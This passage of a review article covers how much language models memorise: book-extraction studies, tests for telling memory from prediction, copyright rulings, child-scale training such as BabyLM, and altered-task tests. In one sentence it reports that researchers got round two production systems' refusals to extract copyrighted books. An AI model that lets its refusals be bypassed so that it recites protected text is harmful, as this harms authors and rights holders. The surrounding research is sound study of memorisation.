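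A person may remember that a fact came from a newspaper, a teacher or a relative. In pretraining, a model usually learns the source of a fact only if the text mentions it. It can attribute "Tyger Tyger, burning bright" to Blake because his name appears beside the poem on many pages, but it has no memory of reading them.

The human and model figures are both in bits but are only roughly comparable. Morris and colleagues' figure for models covers only memory for exact texts. The nearest human equivalent is Landauer's missing-word test, which also compares a reader who has met the text with one who has not. Combined with Smith's betting method, that test could give results in the same unit. The code lengths for pictures are a different kind of quantity, because they depend on an imagined filing system and would stay the same even if the brain used a million bits to store each picture.

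Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million bits measure general knowledge of English, which Morris and colleagues deliberately subtract. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 3.5 million parameters could store that many bits, but a model that small is far less fluent than an adult. Either the estimate leaves out most of what a speaker knows, or models store such knowledge very inefficiently, or both.

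### Models that imitate human forgetting

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested memory for text in the prompt instead. It gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20, the longest list in the test. The models were also close to perfect on the other tasks, which included remembering stories, maps and word lists.

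The researchers then told the models to answer as a human participant would, and in another version reminded them that people have limited memories. On most tasks this made little difference. Examples of real people's answers helped, but only when they came from the same task. Letting a model keep only four short notes on the material and answer from those alone worked better. The limit was four because psychologists think people can hold about four items in mind at once.

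Even when the models' scores looked more human, their mistakes differed from people's. When people got a list of digits wrong, their answer had the right number of digits only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for models that had been reminded of human limits. Those models typically got one or two digits wrong in the middle of an otherwise perfect list. Models working from notes tended to cut the list short. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the reminded models and 94 per cent for those with notes.

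## Released models: how much of their training text can be recovered

Experiments with random strings and invented biographies show how much a model can store, but not what Llama or Gemini has stored. Researchers look for stored text by extraction, which means giving a released model the beginning of a text from its training corpus and checking whether it produces the rest.

### Fifty tokens of prompt, fifty of continuation

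In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, or about 75 words, and give the model the first 50. The model continues by picking the most probable token at every step. It passes only if its next 50 tokens match the original exactly. If it writes "a cat" where the original has "the cat", it fails, even if the other 49 tokens are right.

Chat systems usually draw tokens at random, so a single pass or fail says little about how often a passage would come out in use. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of the correct continuation. They fed the model the whole passage, read off the probability it gave to each of the last 50 tokens, and multiplied them:

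p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent would produce the full 50-token continuation only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the probability of producing the full continuation was at least one in a thousand, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token.

Unfamiliar prose falls far below this threshold. The team tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on a novel published after the model's training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of the novel's roughly 62,000 passages had a continuation with a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

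Both versions of the test miss a passage that a model reproduces with one comma changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a way to estimate how likely a model is to produce a near-copy of a passage, using much less computation than drawing thousands of samples.

### Most books and a few exceptions

Cooper and colleagues applied the probability test to 200 books and 14 open models, moving through each book ten characters at a time. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers had used for training. The researchers chose half of the 200 at random and picked the rest themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

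Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. On random passages from Books3, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded only about 0.6 per cent of the time. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. The table gives the percentage of a book's text that lies in continuations a model would produce at least once in 100, 10 or 2 attempts. Pythia is an open research model.

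| Model | Book | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Harry Potter | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | Harry Potter | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | Harry Potter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The test behind these figures supplies 50 tokens of the real book every time, so it requires already having the book's text. Generating a book from its opening alone is harder, because the model's mistakes become part of the text it continues from. Llama produced a nearly complete copy of Harry Potter this way, starting from just "Mr. and Mrs. D", and the result differed from the original mostly in formatting. The researchers call it an extreme case.

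Developers of commercial systems add training and filters to try to stop them from reciting copyrighted books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these systems in August and September 2025 on 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 was known to have memorised. They asked each system to continue a book from its opening words, then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

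When simply asked, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent. For most of the other books, the systems reproduced 10 per cent or less. When the researchers got round the other two systems' refusals, one reproduced nearly all of four books and the other never got beyond a first chapter. All four systems failed at the first step on *The Duchess War*, a much less famous romance from 2012.

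The researchers tried various settings and mostly reported the best run, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies' models. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok came to about 3,700 words.

Where the systems departed from the original wording, they often kept the characters' names and parts of the plot. Ahmed and colleagues looked at only a few examples, but the pattern resembles how people remember the meaning of a passage after forgetting its wording.

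### What makes a text recoverable

How much of a text can be recovered from a model depends most on how often the text was repeated in training. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on passages from old books. After 128 exposures to each passage, the model could continue most of them for 500 tokens with almost no mistakes.

Much of the effect of fame probably also comes from repetition, since people quote famous books all over the web. The seven largest models in the 200-book study had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both containing widely copied quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech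 by Barack Obama. A model may therefore recite a few sentences of a book without having trained on the book itself.

Larger models generally memorise more, but size explains only part of the variation. Llama 3.1 had memorised 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of about the same size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4 and 6 per cent. Newer Llama models also tended to have memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Differences in the training data and in how often each book appeared in it may well explain this, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

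Language models memorise some passages after very few exposures. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the Pythia models' training data with those that occurred five times or fewer. For the frequent passages, training on other text kept undoing what the model had learned, and each new copy restored it. For the rare ones, the other text had almost no effect on average, so they survived without repetition. The study used only 32 passages of each kind, and it doesn't explain why training on other text leaves a particular rare passage intact.

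Developers can prevent much of this recitation by changing the training loss. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced a loss that ignores a small share of the tokens. If it ignores "cat" in "The dog barked at the cat", the model still receives the word as input but isn't trained to predict it there. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess at that point and can easily diverge from the text. The 50 tokens before each word determine whether the loss skips it, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, leaving out 2 per cent of tokens this way prevented long recitation even after 128 exposures, and the models did about as well on general tests as normally trained ones.

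The Swiss Apertus models are a large-scale trial of the method. *Apertus* (2025) compared how the finished models continued the inserted passages from old books with how they continued books they had never processed. On average, the continuations of inserted passages were hardly closer to the originals, even when a passage had been repeated 128 times. The models came close to reciting only 22 of the 10,672 test passages, and those 22 all came from canonical works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the US Constitution.

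The method failed on these works because the web has many slightly different copies of them. The preceding 50 tokens determine whether the loss skips a word, so an extra line break can cause a word skipped in one copy to be counted in another. Across enough copies, the model trains on every word.

### Recitation that nobody asked for

Extraction tests show what a model can be made to recite, but ordinary users rarely begin by typing 50 tokens from a training document. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tried other prompts on three open models with public training data and checked every output against the whole training corpus. The table shows how often an output of up to 256 tokens contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

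| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4 to 0.9% |
| New sentences that resemble the training data | 1.4 to 2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0 to 13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9 to 41.4% |

The 41.4 per cent comes from OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Without a prompt, it mostly wrote code and coding exercises. The other models produced software licences, templated web pages and formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers. Such texts occur many times in a corpus, so a model should produce them when it has no prompt.

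Repetition in the corpus doesn't fully explain why models reproduce training text, though. One of the models, Comma, reproduced passages that occur only once in its corpus in 6.6 per cent of unprompted outputs and 5.1 per cent of outputs prompted with training text.

Even when the prompt came from a training document, the models gave that document's true continuation only 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so the standard test would have missed them. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, so the rates for ChatGPT or Claude could be higher or lower.

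### Memory or good prediction

A capable model can reproduce some passages just by predicting well. Cooper and colleagues therefore argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that reproduction is evidence of memory only if the model does better on training text than on comparable text it cannot have read. In an extreme case, a capable model asked to repeat a sentence in its prompt will do so perfectly, whether the sentence comes from its training text or is newly written.

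Some published methods have a less obvious version of the same fault. One counts a sentence as memorised if a search finds a short prompt that makes the model output it. By this test, Llama 2 has memorised the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But Cooper and colleagues got the same model to output a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after its training, so the method can't show that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

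Their own procedure has three steps:

1. Collect control passages of the same kind as the training passages but from after the model's training cutoff.
2. Run an identical test on both sets.
3. Set the threshold so high that only a chosen share of the controls, such as one in a thousand, would pass, and count a training passage as memorised only if it clears that threshold.

On Wikipedia articles, the model reproduces ten-token endings far more often than 50-token endings, but about a quarter of its apparent recall of the short endings needed no memory. So many controls also score highly on the short endings that the threshold for claiming memorisation has to be higher. With a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, the procedure supports a claim of memorisation for only 1.06 per cent of passages with ten-token endings, compared with 2.64 per cent of those with 50-token endings.

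Matched controls can also reveal memorisation that the usual tests miss. Researchers paired each of four books with a newer one by the same author, and used the newer book's highest score as the threshold for memorisation. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, Llama 3.1 had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

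Most of that text would never come out in practice. A 95 per cent chance of seeing a continuation with a probability of 10⁻²¹ requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* can be recovered word for word. The paper therefore proposes calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and comes out within a realistic number of attempts.

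Good controls are hard to find. The newer book in the *Hunger Games* pair quotes Poe's "The Raven", which is certainly in the training data, and the researchers had to remove such quotations by hand. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so there is no new Sherlock Holmes story of his to compare with the old ones. Each threshold for a book is also based on only one control book and has no known error rate, so the percentages for whole books are less reliable than those for Wikipedia.

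Researchers can also separate memory from prediction by deleting a passage and retraining the model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 passages and a small OLMo 2 model, which still completed 74.4 per cent.

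Near-copies in the training data explain these results better than the idea that models can write a text without having read it. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that many of the passages their model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, such as pages from a genealogy website that invite visitors to find relatives with a particular surname. Deleting one such page from the training data leaves the near-identical pages for all the other surnames.

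Liu and colleagues checked a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-copies of every one. When they deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1 per cent of the passages, and these were increasingly predictable sequences, such as Roman numerals in order. They found no case that required creative generalisation. Their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so a much stronger one might predict more.

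### The share of a corpus

When tested on 50-token continuations, large models reproduce less than one per cent of ordinary training passages. The rate is about 0.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 on Books3 and 0.74 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on Wikipedia. The matched comparison raises the OLMo 2 figure to between 2 and 3 per cent. Rates of this size are consistent with the storage experiments, because at 3.6 bits per parameter a 70-billion-parameter Llama has room for about 0.5 per cent of the unpredictable detail in its corpus.

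Books and encyclopedia articles are not a fair sample of a web corpus, however. Boilerplate would push the recoverable share up, and pages that nobody copied would push it down. A model may also have memorised a passage that a test fails to recover. Llama 3.1 reproduced 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. The evidence therefore supports about one per cent as a minimum for texts like these, and rules out the idea that models generally keep their corpus word for word.

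One per cent is still far beyond any person. For our two-hour-a-day reader, it would be about six million words, or 70 novels.

### Readers and copies in court

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, but they disagreed about whether training a model is like teaching a person. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer, and said the plaintiffs' complaint was like objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a child who learns from books doesn't enable others to produce countless competing works. He ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

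Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors had shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Both decisions come from trial courts and do not bind other judges. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the remaining claims in *Bartz*, which concerned its pirated copies.

A Munich court went further in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, it held that song lyrics memorised in a model are copies, as are the lyrics in its output. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it in January 2026. *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (n-tv, 2026) reports that the same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno, over songs such as "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young". *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance,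 2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards detail and still counts as a copy.

The High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also in November 2025. American courts have not yet decided whether a model can itself be a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect them to rule that it can, but only of works that are easy to extract from it. (Lemley has represented the AI companies in several of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.) By that standard, Llama 3.1 would not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, for whom the case against Meta is named, but it would contain a copy of *Harry Potter*.

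## Training experiments: models given as much language as a child

Released models have processed thousands of lifetimes of text, so their fluency doesn't show how much text a learner needs to become fluent. To find out, researchers train models from scratch on about as many words as a child encounters, then test what the models have learned.

### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition, first held in 2023, to train the best possible language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers based both limits on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). At that rate, a child hears 10 million words in the first two to five years and 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million.

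A little over half of the original corpus was speech, mostly film subtitles. The rest came from children's books, older literature and Wikipedia, including its Simple English edition. Only 5 per cent of the corpus was speech addressed to children, because transcripts of it are scarce. The BabyLM Challenge rules for 2026 now let entrants build their own corpus within the word limit. In the first two rounds, a model could go through its text any number of times. The limit is now ten passes, though *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that entrants can still use as much computation as they like.

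Every entry takes the same tests, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists those for the 2026 round. Some measure grammar and knowledge of word meanings directly. Others require fine-tuning the model first, for example to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A third group compares the model with people, testing whether readers slow down at words the model gives low probabilities and whether the model learns words in roughly the order children do.

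The most successful entries changed the training task. The 2023 winners used a masked model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next word. It did better on the challenge's tests than Meta's Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained on both tasks, and the 2025 winners hid easy words less often than hard ones. Some early entrants also got good results by using shorter stretches of text or by training a small model to imitate another.

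Many entrants trained their models on simple text first and complex text later, as a school would. This mostly failed when people chose the order, but methods that adjust the order to the model's progress have done better.

Adding images or conversation to training has not shown a clear advantage over text alone. Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge have been free to use images since the first round, but when images got their own track in 2024, no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. In 2025 a new track let models learn from a larger model's feedback. The larger model is an imperfect stand-in for a parent, because it may pass on what it learned from far more text than any child meets. According to the challenge's website, the organisers merged the image and feedback options into the main tracks in 2026 and added a multilingual track, with tests in English, Dutch and Chinese.

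### Choosing the grammatical sentence

BLiMP, the best-known grammar test in the challenge, consists of minimal pairs. These are pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point, such as:

- The dogs near the cat bark.
- The dogs near the cat barks.

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will fail here, because it will choose "barks" to go with "cat". The sentences have to be nearly identical because probability depends heavily on subject matter. A correct sentence about an ibex may well be less probable than an ungrammatical one about a dog. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

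In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the winning models and related ones with people. Twenty adults judged 335 pairs each. Individually they chose the expected sentence nearly 90 per cent of the time, and their pooled answers were right for 96 per cent of pairs. GPT-BERT scored highest of the models in the review, with 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. The best model that predicts only the next word reached 75 per cent with 100 million words. The reviewers consider adults a fair standard because several studies suggest that children process syntax much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

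Models trained on so little text do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first one produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children seldom hear sentences that show which one to move, yet they learn to do it correctly, and linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition take this as a sign that part of grammar is inborn. On a test of such constructions, a small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent. On questions, models of this type scored barely above chance, even with 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently performs at a human level on any of the syntax tests they reviewed.

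If a model mastered such questions from 100 million words, it would prove that a learner with no built-in grammar can do so. The failures don't prove that this is impossible, because another method might succeed. Bazin and colleagues therefore say that the results neither refute nor confirm Chomsky's argument.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show how children learn. A model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion, while a child hears most sentences once. The organisers reply that people also replay experiences in memory. The source of the text also seems to make little difference to how well models learn grammar. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Either the two kinds of text are equally informative about basic grammar, or children use something in speech that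 the models can't, such as who is talking to them.

### Models trained on one family's speech

BabyLM mostly compares ways of training. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead kept the training the same and varied the text. They used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children, aged 6 to 36 months, wore cameras at home. They trained models on each family's speech separately and on all the families' speech combined. The results below are for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

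| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (%) | Word similarity (correlation) | Properties of categories (%) | World knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2 | 0.05 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| The family with the most speech | 726,000 | 58.1 | 0.04 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1 | 0.15 | 50.5 | 50.1 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on three of the tests and a correlation of zero on word similarity, which measures how well the model agrees with people about which words have similar meanings. The category test checks whether a model given the information that a "wug" is a dog assigns a higher probability to the wug having a dog's properties. In the world knowledge test, the model has to choose the more plausible of two continuations.

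Grammar scores improved clearly with more text. Word similarity improved a little, and the other two scores stayed at chance or barely above it. One plausible reason is that families rarely say aloud what everybody in the room can see. A parent who calls out "Careful, it's hot!" teaches a toddler something about stoves, but the transcript doesn't mention a stove. The models learned more about meaning and the world from up to 200 million words of invented dialogue between parents and children. But GPT-4 wrote those dialogues, so they contain knowledge from the much larger corpus it was trained on.

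The amounts of text are also very small. All 20 families together supply only as many words as one child hears in between three months and just over two years. A model that learns nothing about the world from this much speech might still do so from ten times as much.

Results varied a good deal from family to family, and the amount of speech explained only part of the variation. The range of vocabulary and the way people took turns in conversation also helped to predict which transcripts would produce better models. The words that models predicted more easily tended to be those that children start saying earlier.

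The variation in grammar scores may have little to do with the families themselves, though. In Feng and Frank's later study of 16 children, every model got the same amount of text. The variance in grammar scores between children was only 0.13 times the variance due to chance, which came from the sampling of each child's sentences and the model's starting parameters. Mixing speech from 18 children instead of using one child's, at the same total length, made new speech easier to predict by about 0.36 bits per word but had no clear effect on grammar.

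### Children speed up, models do not

These experiments compare learners at a fixed amount of text. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, asked how the value of each additional word of input changes as learning goes on. He used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Their parents had filled in a checklist of several hundred common words at least three times, marking the ones the child said.

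Frank started from a simple picture that psychologists call an accumulator. Each word is a bucket, every time the child hears the word a drop falls in, and once the bucket is full the child can say the word. His version allows the drops to change size as the child grows. It gives the odds that a child says a word at an age of t months:

odds = H × e^(ξ − δ) × (t / 18)^κ

H is waking hours in a month, ξ is how efficiently the child learns, δ is how hard the word is, and κ (kappa) is the exponent that describes acceleration. Recordings show that the amount of speech around a child changes little between 8 and 36 months, so age can stand in for the total amount heard. If κ is 1, all drops are the same size, and a child who has heard twice as much has twice the odds of saying any given word. If κ is greater than 1, later drops are bigger.

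Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five sets of records. If a child has a 20 per cent chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 20 months is 47 per cent with κ = 12, compared with 22 per cent with κ = 1. The version of the model with constant drops fits the data very badly. To account for the early words, it has to spread the learning of the whole checklist over 21 years, but the children learned these words by the age of three.

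Frank uses "accelerating returns" to mean that an older toddler learns more words from an hour of speech than the same child did a year before. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

For the comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a child has heard by the age of three. He tracked how well the models predicted 609 words from the checklist and fitted a similar curve to each. The exponents clustered around 1. They also did so when he trained 180 separate models on between half a million and 24 million words, so repeated passes over the same text don't explain the result.

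Each doubling of the training text removed about 20 per cent of the models' remaining avoidable error, whether they had started from one million words or ten million. For children, the corresponding proportion rose with age.

Frank's evidence has several limits. Parents report what a child says, so a toddler who understands a word but can't yet pronounce it isn't counted as knowing it, and some of the acceleration may come from learning to speak clearly. The case for acceleration also rests on statistical fit, since nobody has experimentally changed a child's experience. All the models were GPT-2s of the same size, so a larger or differently trained model might behave differently.

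The exponents are also hard to compare because a parent's tick is all or nothing, while a model's prediction of a word can improve by tiny steps. If a child needs exactly a thousand exposures to learn a word, the parent's record jumps from no to yes almost overnight, which looks like a large κ even though every exposure counted the same. Frank fitted the models' type of curve to the children's data and still found exponents far above 1, but the two curves still measure different things. The contrast between children and models is probably real, because children come to learn words from far fewer exposures, but its size, at more than ten to one, is much less certain.

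Frank suggests that children's learning accelerates because their memory and speed of processing improve as they mature, and because they use the language they already know to work out new words. A child who knows "dog" and hears "ibex" while looking at a dog and an unfamiliar animal can guess that the new word refers to the unfamiliar one. Models can also learn to learn to some extent. In the storage experiments they memorised random strings faster with practice, but Frank's models didn't show this effect in ordinary word learning.

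### More computation in place of more text

Frank trained his models with conventional methods, which don't get the most out of a small corpus. Developers have usually had more text than they had the computing power to process. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* what the best method would be if text were scarce and computation unlimited.

Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. Training a larger model and repeating the text more often helps only up to a point, after which the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kim and colleagues found two remedies. One was to shrink the parameters steadily during training, up to 30 times as strongly as developers normally do. (Frank's GPT-2 models had none of this shrinking.) The other was to train several models separately on the same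 text and average their predictions, which is called an ensemble. Each model seems to learn somewhat different patterns, so the average predicts better than any one of them.

An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models predicted new text as well as a conventionally trained model would with 3.75 times as much data. The researchers extended the trend to infinitely many, infinitely large models and estimated a limit of 5.17 times as much data. They also trained a single small model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit at an eighth of its size.

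Others have since gone further with 100 million tokens. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) used an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total to match a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain. In June, *q0*, by Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), raised the gain to 12.9 times. They saved 128 or more copies of a few models during training, rather than training every member of the ensemble from scratch. They trained each new copy partly on the predictions of the one before, then gave more weight to the copies that contributed most on fresh text. Reaching 12.9 times took 960 passes over the data. The gain was 16 times when measured by accuracy on three simple question-answering tests.

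*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) may extend these gains. It reports a loss more than 0.15 nats below that of an earlier recipe for small corpora. But such gains require a lot of computing and time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that the best result may take so many consecutive training steps that it would be impractical however many chips were used.

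Artificial data has been less useful at this scale. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, first trained models on data such as long strings of matching brackets, hoping to teach them about nested structure before training them on English. With 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, this warm-up helped when it was added to the normal training. When the total amount of computation was fixed, repeating the real text worked better.

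A corpus of 100 million tokens has about 75 million words, which is near the top of BabyLM's range for a 12-year-old. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that language models typically need 1,000 or 10,000 times as much data as a child gets. The table shows how much of the gap the 12.9-fold gain would close under each of these estimates and for Llama 3's corpus. Its last column measures the gap in factors of ten, so reducing a thousandfold gap to a hundredfold one closes a third of it.

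| Text for a standard model | Gap to 100 million tokens | Gap left after the gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 1,000 times | 78 times | 37% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 10,000 times | 775 times | 28% |
| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 150,000 times | 11,600 times | 21% |

The last row sets too high a standard, because Llama 3 learned law, medicine and programming along with English, and no 12-year-old knows all that. For basic grammar the gap is much smaller. GPT-BERT gained five points on BLiMP when its training text grew from 10 to 100 million words. If another tenfold increase added five more points, it would pass the individual human score. This is a guess from two measurements, and more text might help GPT-BERT less because it already gets more out of its text than a standard model does. More text also might not help with the rarer constructions, where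 models trained on 50 million words did no better than those trained on 10 million.

Researchers narrowed the gap considerably within about a year, but the new methods may not supply the feature that Frank found missing. Kim and colleagues tested theirs on up to 1.6 billion tokens, and its advantage over conventional training stayed at about the same multiple as the amount of data grew. A model that learns five times as much from every token still has constant returns. If Frank is right about children, it would start ahead of a conventional model but still fall behind a child, as the conventional model does.

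## Behavioural tests: altered, disguised and unfamiliar problems

A child-sized corpus is too small to contain most test questions, but the training data of the models that people use every day may contain almost any of them. To get around this, researchers take a task that a model does well, alter it so that the remembered answer is wrong but the general method still works, and measure how far the score falls.

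### Adding in base 9

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a one in the second column stands for nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 25 in base 9:

1. 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine with three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. 4 + 2 + 1 is seven. Write 7.

The answer is 73 in base 9, while in ordinary arithmetic it is 72. A model that recalls the familiar sum will answer 72, and one that applies the carrying rule in base 9 will get 73. A sum without a carry, such as 23 + 41 = 64, comes out the same in both bases, so it can't distinguish the two models.

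Wrong answers can also suggest why a model failed. If it writes 72, it has probably fallen back on ordinary arithmetic, but if it writes 75, it has more likely just miscalculated.

A model may score lower in base 9 even if it was not reciting memorised answers in base 10. It may have misunderstood the instruction, or it may know the general rule but apply it less reliably for lack of practice. Most adults would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, even though they understand carrying, so the comparison works best when people take the altered test too.

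### Results from 2023 and 2024

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other commercial models of undisclosed size on altered versions of 11 tasks. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 and much less well in other bases. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the rarely used bases 9 and 11. Still, the models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, so they had learned something more general than a list of answers.

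*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely English sentence, but 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so the model must have been biased towards probable text. In 2024, McCoy's team repeated the test with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Its accuracy was far better overall, but still ranged from 92 per cent on the likeliest messages to 47 per cent on the least likely.

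Also in 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school word problems into templates for a test called GSM-Symbolic. Changing the names and numbers hardly affected GPT-4o. A harder version added irrelevant remarks. For example, when a problem mentioned that two of the pears somebody picked were small, many models subtracted those two. Accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and by 17.5 for o1-preview.

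People make similar mistakes. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six worked out an age from the numbers. Familiar content also affects how well adults reason. Richard Griggs and James Cox found in 1982 that about three quarters of students picked the right cards to check a rule about the legal drinking age, while none did so for a rule of the same form about letters and numbers.

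Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models letter puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", then shuffled the alphabet. People's scores held up much better than the models'. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve the shuffled puzzles when allowed to write and run code, which suggests that it had trouble with counting along the unfamiliar alphabet, not with the analogy itself.

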